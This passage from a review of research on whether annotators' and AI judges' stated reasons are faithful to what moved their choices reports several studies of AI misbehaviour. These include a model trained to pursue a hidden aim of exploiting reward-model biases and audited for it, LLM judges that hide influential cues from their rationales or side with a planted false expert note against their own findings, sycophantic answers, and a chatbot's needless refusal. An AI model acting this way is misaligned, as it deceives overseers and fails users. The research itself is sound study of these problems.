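An experimenter has to suspect a feature before editing it, and searches of preference data can supply candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) recovered patterns of length, formatting and apologetic refusals in RewardBench 2 without a predefined list of features. The explainer in *RewardExplainer* also works without such a list, and it found six candidates for one reward model, including a preference for answers that repeat details the user gave.

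Researchers can test every possible response if each is only a single word or word fragment. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabularies, roughly 128,000 to 256,000 words and fragments each. "Love" and "freedom" scored near the top. One model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores, alongside fragments of computer code, and terms for other minority groups also scored badly. The researchers suspect that such words occur mostly in the rejected responses of harmlessness data. A low score alone doesn't prove a bias, because a group of people is a strange answer to the question, but it gives experimenters something to test next, for example by swapping one group's name for another's in an ordinary response.

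None of these searches had a known answer, so nobody can say what they missed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Anthropic, describes a test that had a known answer. The team invented 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of the biases. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

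Four teams who did not know about this aim then examined the model for worrying behaviour. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the aim. They searched the training documents, looked at sparse-autoencoder features and tried prompts designed to expose hidden behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not discover the aim.

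This is encouraging evidence that auditors can find a bias without suspecting it in advance, but the conditions were favourable. The training documents described the invented biases in plain language, so a text search could lead auditors to them. No such document exists when a reward model learns to favour length from pairwise labels. The audit also examined a language model trained to produce responses that reward models score highly, not a reward model itself. Finally, four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck.

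## Whether people's stated reasons are what moved them

Psychologists tested people's explanations with controlled changes long before anyone tested reward models that way. They vary one feature of a choice, measure whether it affects what people choose, and ask the same people for their reasons. If the feature affects the choices but nobody mentions it, people's stated reasons leave out part of what influenced them.

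### Stockings and job applicants

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed such experiments and added several of their own. In the best-known one, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings had the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

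In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either friendly or cold. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. These students said the three features had made them dislike the teacher, and denied that their dislike had affected how they rated the features. An annotator put off by a response's tone could make the same mistake and report that its content was poor.

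Nisbett and Wilson propose that people infer plausible causes for their judgments rather than observing the actual ones, and that this inference feels like introspection. If so, people's stated reasons should be accurate when the true cause is obvious.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Participants read a job applicant's file that varied in five details, such as whether she had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They judged her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed how such details would influence their own judgments. The table shows how closely participants' reports correlated with the details' actual effects and with the outsiders' guesses.

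| Judgment of the applicant | Reports and true effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Most people know what ought to count as a sign of intelligence, and participants accurately reported what had influenced their view of hers, but outsiders guessed just as well. Participants' reports on the other three qualities were inaccurate but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because each correlation covers only five details and a fairly strong relationship could produce a correlation near zero by chance. Critics who reanalysed the data also concluded that participants had some access to their reasons.

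The comparison with outsiders is still a good test, because a stated reason shows special insight only if it is more accurate than a stranger's guess. Developers could run this test on preference data by using a language model as the stranger, since Just and colleagues' model already explains other people's choices. If annotators' reasons predicted their later choices no better than the model's did, there would be little point in paying annotators to write reasons.

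*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is about. A shopper may report truthfully that one pair seemed softer, without knowing that its position made it seem so. In the same way, an annotator who writes "more thorough" may have found the response thorough only because it was long. The stated reason then accurately describes part of the judgment but does not reveal the bias towards length.

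### Defending a rejected face

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

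People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at once. Including people who claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26 percent. People did not notice more often when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Some people justified their supposed choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example praising a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Explanations of swapped choices were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people normally invent their reasons, in which case the accuracy of a report would need to be proved.

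### Fifty annotators, 200 swaps

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, they saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. It did not show the other response or indicate which was A and which was B.

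Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, missing 91 percent, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant, given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other, which wrongly calls Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu also used language models to sort the content of each justification by where it came from. The models were not given information about which swaps participants had noticed, and their sorting was then checked manually.

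| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Cited content from the rejected response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Cited content from the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91 percent figure therefore gives a misleading picture of the reasons. Among participants who missed a swap but wrote something specific, 62 percent of the justifications matched the response they had chosen. These people may have written from memory without rereading the page, in which case they missed the swap because they already had a reason in mind. About a fifth of all justifications clearly defended the rejected response, which is still a lot for text a developer might use to train a judge.

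### What a missed swap leaves open

When people defend a choice they never made, they evidently produce reasons without consulting what moved them. Detail and confidence are therefore weak evidence that a rationale is faithful. Invented reasons look much like real ones, which is a problem for methods that train judges to reproduce annotators' reasons.

This doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody swaps the photographs. Someone may know why they chose A but, when handed B, trust the experimenter and try to answer. Johansson and colleagues could identify some invented reasons only because those reasons described the wrong face. Without a swap, a reason that fits the chosen face may be either remembered or made up, and the researchers can't tell which with this method.

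The conditions also made the swaps easy to miss. Participants had no reason to suspect a swap, and Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most would have noticed if told to look. Wu's participants may not have cared much about their choices, since they agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56 percent of the time. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

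Noticing a swap is also an imperfect test of self-knowledge, because some people who notice may be keeping track of what they did rather than what they preferred. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when they had reached them by the wrong movement.

The 91 percent figure is also not an error rate for preference labels. Wu's participants clicked on their choice before the swap, so the recorded label was correct, and ordinary annotation has no swaps.

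### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu tried a version of the experiment on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged 200 pairs and explained its choices, then received a calm message that said it had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. But unlike the human participants, the models could look up what they had chosen, because their original answers were still in the conversation.

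When the original answer gave a choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Wu concludes that models detect the false claim by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves, but six models detected it nearly every time, with or without an explanation to match.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched to the other response 91 percent of the time. The models tested were mostly small or older, so the rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

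### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To measure how much harm wrong labels do, Wu's final experiment trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF data after reversing a random share of the training labels. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on correct test labels by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at about 16 percent wrong labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

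Wu treats this as hidden damage that accuracy fails to reveal, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts much of it. If annotators prefer a response with probability $P$ and a share $s$ of labels is reversed at random, the data show a preference of

$$P' = (1-s)P + s(1-P) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\big(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With $P = 0.88$ and $s = 0.16$, $P'$ is 0.76. The gap in scores falls from 2 points to about 1.1, but the same response stays ahead. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, random errors weaken every preference but reverse none. When half are wrong, the labels contain no information and, as expected, Wu's reward models did no better than chance at picking responses.

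Two other results are more worrying. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them reversed, so noisy labels seem to make a reward model rely more on length. Errors also did far more harm when Wu concentrated them on the pairs with the closest scores. Annotators probably make most of their errors on close pairs too, although Wu tested this only indirectly. In that test, the language models accepted false claims about their choices more often when their original choice had disagreed with the human label.

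### Ratings with no preference behind them

An annotator who had no preference can't give a faithful reason for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data often includes ratings from annotators who had no real preference. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases where one annotator had rated an identical exchange more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that in 25 of these cases the content gave no real basis for a preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

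In another 14 cases, they think the annotator formed a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator could have given a sincere reason for either rating.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these examples for their inconsistency, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. In a wider set of 683 near-identical pairs of ratings, 20 percent differed by 15 points or more.

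In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, less consistent annotators also gave lower ratings. Leaving them out reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, mostly because the consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between responses of clearly different quality probably reflect real preferences.

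### When explaining changes the choice

Asking people for reasons can also change their judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students judge brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than students who only gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, others rated every course on every attribute, and both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither.

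Wilson and Schooler give the two effects different explanations. Analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that are poor guides to quality, and people then choose by those criteria. Rating many attributes makes judgments more moderate, so the options seem more alike. HelpSteer2's annotators similarly rated five attributes of each response before choosing.

On this account, people could report their reasons accurately and still make worse choices. For example, a student might decide that good jam should be chunky, pick the chunkiest, and accurately give chunkiness as the reason. However, the jam study was small, and expert opinion is a questionable standard for what someone else should enjoy.

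Crowdsourcing research suggests the opposite. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgment. Across more than 10,000 judgments, workers who had to copy an excerpt agreed with experts more often, even though this analysis ignored the excerpts. After workers had done 20 tasks, the requirement added only about two seconds per task, with an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without.

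Accuracy improved further when a second worker reviewed each judgment and its excerpt, and when the team discarded judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers'. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiment at greater length, so it is not an independent replication.

The two lines of research are compatible. A worker paid per task gains by clicking without reading, and having to supply an excerpt makes that harder, because finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job properly. Students tasting jam had no such incentive to skip the work. Relevance also depends on what the page contains, so looking for evidence can correct a hasty judgment, whereas the students had no text to check.

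The better labels are evidence that asking for reasons improves the data, but not that the reasons reveal what moved people. A worker could decide at a glance and look for a supporting excerpt afterwards.

### What annotators read before choosing

A record of what annotators read can rule out some of their stated reasons. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of responses from HH-RLHF to 300 people. The text was blurred except under the mouse pointer. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

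Annotators often chose without finishing the responses. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. Some skipped words are "a" or "the", but those occur throughout a text, so they don't explain why annotators skipped more near the end. If an annotator writes that a response omits a warning, and the warning is in a last line they never uncovered, we know the stated reason is false. We also know how the mistake arose, which we could not learn from the rationale alone.

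A record of what annotators read can't by itself confirm their stated reasons, because people may read a passage without being moved by it. In 38 percent of trials, annotators returned to the response they chose, and in 25 percent they returned to the one they rejected. They may have been looking for support for a decision they had already made, or rereading may have helped them decide.

Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. After each choice, de Langis and colleagues also asked for a reason, but offered only a short list of options such as "More Helpful" and "More Accurate". These reasons are too broad to match to particular lines. With free-text reasons, researchers could use the same method to check claims about specific passages.

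The study found no tendency to prefer the response on the left or the right. The position effect in the stocking experiment therefore doesn't occur in every comparison, and it may be strongest when the options don't differ.

### When stated reasons are likelier to be accurate

Together these studies suggest several conditions under which annotators' reasons deserve more trust, but few of the conditions have had a direct test.

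| Condition | Tested? |
|---|---|
| The true cause is noticeable and an obvious reason for the judgment | Yes, in the job-applicant experiment, with only five details |
| The person has learned explicit rules for judging | Partly, in studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers |
| The person gives the reason soon after choosing | No, although Nisbett and Wilson predict it |
| The preference is strong | Only indirectly, in Wu's tests of language models |
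| The reason cites an error that others can check | Not directly |
| The person gives the reason before choosing | Not directly |

Nisbett and Wilson report that the psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, how much weight they gave to each piece of information. But they may simply have recited the rules from their training. Annotators could recite detailed guidelines in the same way, and their reasons would then be accurate only as far as they had followed the guidelines.

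Reasons that point to checkable errors look more promising than reasons based on taste. If an annotator objects to a wrong date, anyone can confirm the error, which at least rules out an invented fault. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, letting people keep or remove statements about their preferences improved predictions for moral dilemmas but not for films. This fits the idea that taste is harder to explain, though neither task involved factual errors.

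Even a real error may not have affected the choice. A researcher could test this by correcting the date and showing the pair to new annotators. If they rejected the response as often as the original group did, the error probably didn't affect the choice, however many people had cited it.

Reasons given before a choice are more likely to be faithful, because they can still influence it. Setting criteria before judging relies on the same idea. But Wilson and Schooler's students thought about their reasons before giving their final preferences, and chose worse by the experts' standard. A fair test would randomly assign annotators to explain before or after choosing, and would use pairs that contain a known error and differ in length. It could measure separately whether the order changed how often annotators caught the error and how often they acknowledged that length had influenced them.

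## Whether a model's stated reasons are what moved its verdict

Unlike a human annotator, who may remember the first judgment, a language model can judge the same pair afresh any number of times, so researchers can apply the psychologists' test to a single verdict. They change something that should not matter, such as a label giving the author's age, and run the judge again. If the verdict changes and neither rationale mentions the label, both rationales left out something that influenced the verdict.

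### Swapping the labels on two responses

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset of explanations written on Reddit, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair they added invented labels, for example dating one response to 2025 and the other to 1950. Other labels gave the type of author (expert, human, language model or unknown) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. They then swapped the labels between the two responses and kept everything else the same.

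The team measures the *verdict shift rate*, which is how much more often a judge picks the first response when it carries one label than when it carries the other. It also measures the *cue acknowledgment rate*, the share of rationales that mention the label. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a smaller forerunner with two judges, found that GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72 percent of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42 percent when it was labelled 1950, a verdict shift of 30 points. No rationale in that study mentioned any label.

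The table shows the later study's results for date labels and five of the judges. Positive shifts favour the newer date.

| Judge | Factual answers, shift | Factual answers, acknowledgment | Creative writing, shift | Creative writing, acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
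| Qwen3, 235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |

On factual answers, the date shifted GPT-4o's and Qwen3's verdicts about equally, although Qwen3 often mentioned it and GPT-4o never did. A judge can therefore mention an influence and still be swayed by it. On creative writing, Qwen3 almost never mentioned the date, but its verdicts shifted nearly as much as on factual answers. The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on creative writing, 71 percent, and never mentioned the date.

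Education labels had even stronger effects in some cases. Qwen3 favoured stories by "educated" authors by 74 points but mentioned education in only 13 percent of its rationales. Gender labels had little effect, and no judge mentioned them. Mentioning a label also does not prove that it influenced the verdict. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity labels in 46 percent of its rationales on factual answers, but they shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

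Both measures are cruder than they look. The paper defines the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates

$$\text{shift} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of pairs in which the verdict follows the newer label when the labels swap, $n_{\text{old}}$ is the number in which it follows the older one, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Flips in opposite directions cancel out. A shift of 30 percent means that at least 30 of 100 verdicts flipped, and a shift near zero, as with ethnicity, could hide flips both ways.

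The acknowledgment rate covers all rationales, including those for pairs where the label didn't change the verdict. GPT-4o's 0 percent is still clear evidence, because it includes the rationales for every verdict that flipped. Qwen3's 57 percent is harder to interpret, since the mentions of the date may come mostly from pairs where the date made no difference.

The experiment also made omissions likely. The judges had to give their verdict first and a brief reason second, so the reason could not have guided the verdict as it can in a generative reward model. For factual answers, the instructions named correctness and clarity as the criteria, so the judges knew what kind of reason was expected. With 100 pairs per condition, shifts of a few points could be due to chance, and none of the six judges is close to the leading models of late 2026. A date can also be relevant, since an explanation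 from 1950 may be out of date. A judge could therefore be justified in using the label, but should still have mentioned it in the rationale.

### Influences without a label

The biases that matter most in reward modelling, such as length bias, aren't stated explicitly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small judges for length bias by adding redundant text to one of two summaries. This moved 4 to 11 percent of verdicts towards the padded summary. In 30 to 55 percent of cases, the explanation also used language that fitted the padding, such as praise for a summary's detail. Such an explanation reflects the influence of length only indirectly, by presenting it as a merit.

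Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made them more susceptible to padding, which changed 9 to 14 percent of their verdicts. Padding changed no more than 2 percent under a stricter procedure, in which judges first wrote notes that quoted the texts and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. However, when these judges compared two summaries with the same content, they called a tie 82 to 94 percent of the time, while judges asked only for a verdict and a brief reason almost never did. Some of the note-writing judges' resistance to padding may therefore come from reluctance to choose. Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because judges told to consider the four criteria also called ties 71 to 84 percent of the time, yet padding swayed them most. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

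Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models do a related task, screening job, loan and university applications, and looked for influences the models did not mention. A language model suggested features that might matter and edited applications to add or remove them. The team reported a feature if it changed decisions more than chance would explain and the models cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

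In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, giving its debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each rationale looks sensible alone, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

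Most of the effects were between about 2 and 6 points. The search also found that two models favoured loan applications written in formal language, which is closer to the style biases of reward models. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. When they planted secret biases in a model, their method found 85 percent of them.

### Reasoning first

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether models that reason at length before answering disclose what influenced them. Young gave 12 such models multiple-choice questions with hints, for example that the user favoured a certain answer. Young counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer, which avoids the ambiguity in Qwen3's 57 percent. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases.

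A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, though short answers also have less room for acknowledgments. Either way, a developer who keeps only a judge's final rationale could lose most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same explanations gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

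Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on recent judges, in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Their judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code and query databases to check. The team then added a false note saying a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts a judge had got right without it.

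In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the agent anyway because of the note. In 67 percent of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75 percent of Opus 4.7's, the model likewise investigated, wrote down the right conclusion and then sided with the expert. A reader can spot this because the findings contradict the verdict. Con-J's vaguer rationales gave a similar warning when they no longer matched its verdicts. The smaller judges more often invented support for the note or stopped looking once they found some, and those failures are harder to see in the text.

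An omission doesn't always make a rationale false, since no explanation can list everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by sampling many explanations of the same answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the share of cases in which one small model's explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90 percent with 16 samples. The share stayed below 50 percent for two other models, and more samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. Length may behave more like the formatting and metadata hints, because the judge has no statement about length to quote. A person reviewing a verdict also normally reads only one rationale.

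### Training a model to admit an influence

Asking a model what influenced its answer may not be enough to find out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a reason into models' private reasoning, then asked the models why an expected item was missing from the answer. The models tended not to name the inserted reason.

Training can change this. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward explanations that let someone else predict what the model would do if the circumstances changed:

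1. The model answers a question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion.
2. A second model reads the explanation given with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its explanation to state whether the cue influenced it.
4. Training makes explanations that allow correct predictions more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

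Before training, the second model detected 12 percent of the answers that a cue had changed on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training it detected 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The low rate of false alarms shows that the model had not simply learned to report that a cue had changed its answer whenever one was present.

The training does not discourage the model from following the cue, so its explanation can be faithful while its answer is still sycophantic. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't wrong. The trained model explains why it was wrong, says it will adjust its response to the user's view, and answers that it wasn't.

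The method also worked poorly for cues against an answer. A combined score for detection and false alarms rose only from 53 to 57 percent for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour. That could be a serious weakness in a judge, which often has to explain why a response lost. Hase and Potts tested question answering, not comparing responses, but a developer could use the same steps with padding as the cue.

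A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so *RewardExplainer* uses a separate model to explain it. When this explainer had only learned to imitate GPT-4o, 25 to 40 percent of its reasons passed the editing tests. Training it on the results of such tests raised the range to 38 to 48 percent.

### What rationales do to their readers

A reviewer who reads a judge's rationale may adopt the judge's mistake. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o had written arguments for and against each answer. The table gives the average ratings from 3,000 new judgments and an earlier set made without arguments.

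| Questions | Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Right | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Social situations | Wrong | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| General knowledge | Right | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| General knowledge | Wrong | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

On questions about social situations, people found a wrong answer with an argument for it as plausible as a right answer with an argument against it. A judge's rationale usually praises one response and criticises the other, so both effects could push a reviewer towards whichever response the judge chose. Unexpectedly, arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta's team suggests that defending something obvious makes people doubt it. Different people gave the ratings without arguments, so the smaller changes are less certain than the large gap between the last two columns.

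Having another model do the review does not solve the problem. The 17 language models in the same study were also swayed, and unlike people, they rated right answers higher after reading arguments for them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that when models judged answers about images, ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

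Explanations can also help people catch mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI. When they saw only the AI's answer, they recovered from 27.5 percent of its errors. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they recovered from 47.5 percent, still less than half, and accepted more of the AI's correct answers. Explanations may have helped in this study and misled in the other because LSAT questions contain the information needed to test an argument, whereas the plausibility of a social situation is partly a matter of opinion, but the tasks differed in other ways too.

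### A true reason that played no part

Faithfulness matters less if a reader only needs to know whether the stated reason is true. Suppose a judge rejects response A and writes that A gives the wrong date for a treaty. Whether the date is wrong doesn't depend on whether it moved the verdict.

| | The date moved the verdict | The date did not move the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The date is wrong | A sound judgment | A useful correction that hides the real influence |
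| The date is right | A sincere mistake that a reader can fix | An invented justification |

A reader can check whether the date is wrong by looking it up. Testing whether the error moved the verdict requires correcting the date and asking for a new judgment, as with annotators. If the judge still rejects A, the error was not necessary for the verdict, but it may have contributed, because A could have another fault serious enough to make it lose on its own.

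For some purposes, a stated reason only needs to be correct. When Con-J's subtraction showed that a label was wrong, a developer could correct the label without knowing whether the subtraction had affected Con-J's verdict. A chatbot can likewise fix a real error that a judge points out, even if that error didn't affect the verdict.

Checking the claims in a rationale can also expose a bad verdict. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), researchers forced a fact-checking model to give a false verdict and then let it write the justification. The justification contradicted the verdict in 44 percent of cases, contained logical errors in 37 percent, and cited invented facts in 13 percent, all of which a careful reader could in principle catch.

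But those verdicts were false, so the model had no sound argument for them. Factual checks work less well against a judge that prefers the longer of two decent responses because of its length. As with DeCert, the judge's rationale passes if it cites a real fault in the shorter response. A researcher could expose such a judge by planting the same error in short and long responses and counting how often the rationales report it in each.

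## Which reasons count as quality and which as bias

Suppose a developer runs that test and finds that length moved a judge's verdicts. Calling this a bias takes a second step, because the argument has two premises:

1. The length of the response moved the choice.
2. Length should not have counted in this case.

A faithful explanation or a controlled change to the response can establish the first premise, but not the second, which is about what the judge should have done and therefore needs a standard.

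Researchers who measure bias have to supply the second premise themselves. Fein and colleagues are unusually open about it. Before testing reward models for length bias, they state a "normative target", which is that length alone should not change the reward when correctness stays the same. They also state one for hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ a hedge, an unbiased reward model that can do the task should satisfy

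$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Most people would accept this ranking for school maths. It is less convincing for a patient's question about recovery, where even a good doctor can't be sure. There, a confident prediction that happens to come true may deserve a lower score than a hedged one, so a reward model could depart from the ranking without being biased.

### Can a good reason supply the standard?

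One might reply that a good reason supports both premises. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit and what happens if the tenant leaves early. An annotator prefers the longer of two answers "because it covers leaving early". This reason seems to show both what led to the choice and that the choice was sound.

The reply is partly right. The reason describes the feature as coverage instead of length, and hardly anyone objects to counting coverage of the user's question. But the reason persuades us only because we already accept coverage as a standard. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 participants in the PRISM survey said about how an AI should behave. One participant wanted responses that align with their religious views. That reason is just as clear, but people will disagree about whether it should count.

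Annotators can have both a good and a bad reason for the same preference. Suppose they pick the longer answer 80 percent of the time when the extra text adds a point about leaving early, and 60 percent of the time when it only repeats earlier points. The added point explains part of their preference, but they also like length for its own sake.

Some reasons use words that describe and evaluate a response at once, without stating the standard behind the evaluation. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts. For example, "thorough" and "padded" can describe the same 400 words. To separate the description from the evaluation, a reader has to ask what the extra text contains and whether this user needed it.

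### Length, politeness and refusal

Extra length counts as quality when it gives users something they need, such as a missing case, evidence for a claim or the long answer they asked for. It counts as bias when the judge prefers the longer answer even though a shorter one would have served users as well. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but notes that people often rate detailed explanations above brief, vague ones, so an unbiased preference may still correlate with length.

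A blanket correction, such as ArmoRM's subtraction of verbosity, can therefore remove quality along with bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two ways of reducing the influence of length more than doubled a reward model's failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Counting these as failures again relies on the second premise, because it assumes that the annotators were right about length on those prompts.

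Politeness is less controversial. In the PRISM survey, 22 percent of participants asked for it and only four people asked for the opposite. How much it should count is harder to settle and varies between people. Participants with graduate degrees were about 11 percentage points less likely to ask for politeness. It is sound to prefer the kinder of two equally accurate answers to someone whose father has just died. It is a bias to prefer a courteous answer with the wrong drug dose to a curt one with the right dose, or to rate the curt answer as less accurate because of its tone. Politeness can also turn into agreement with whatever the user believes.

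People disagree more directly about refusals. About 11 percent of PRISM participants mentioned guardrails, such as refusals and warnings. Of these, 65 percent wanted them, 23 percent rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. One critic had asked a chatbot to role-play coming out to a transphobic parent, and it refused, which doesn't seem to have protected anyone.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that a refusal should be a fallback for when no acceptable answer exists, because it breaks no constraint but leaves the user's problem unsolved. By this rule, preferring a refusal is sound when the alternative is instructions for poisoning someone. It is a bias when a safe and useful answer was available and the judge chose the refusal because it looked cautious. Arena users showed the opposite bias when they voted against refusals of toxic requests.

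### Why preferences need norms

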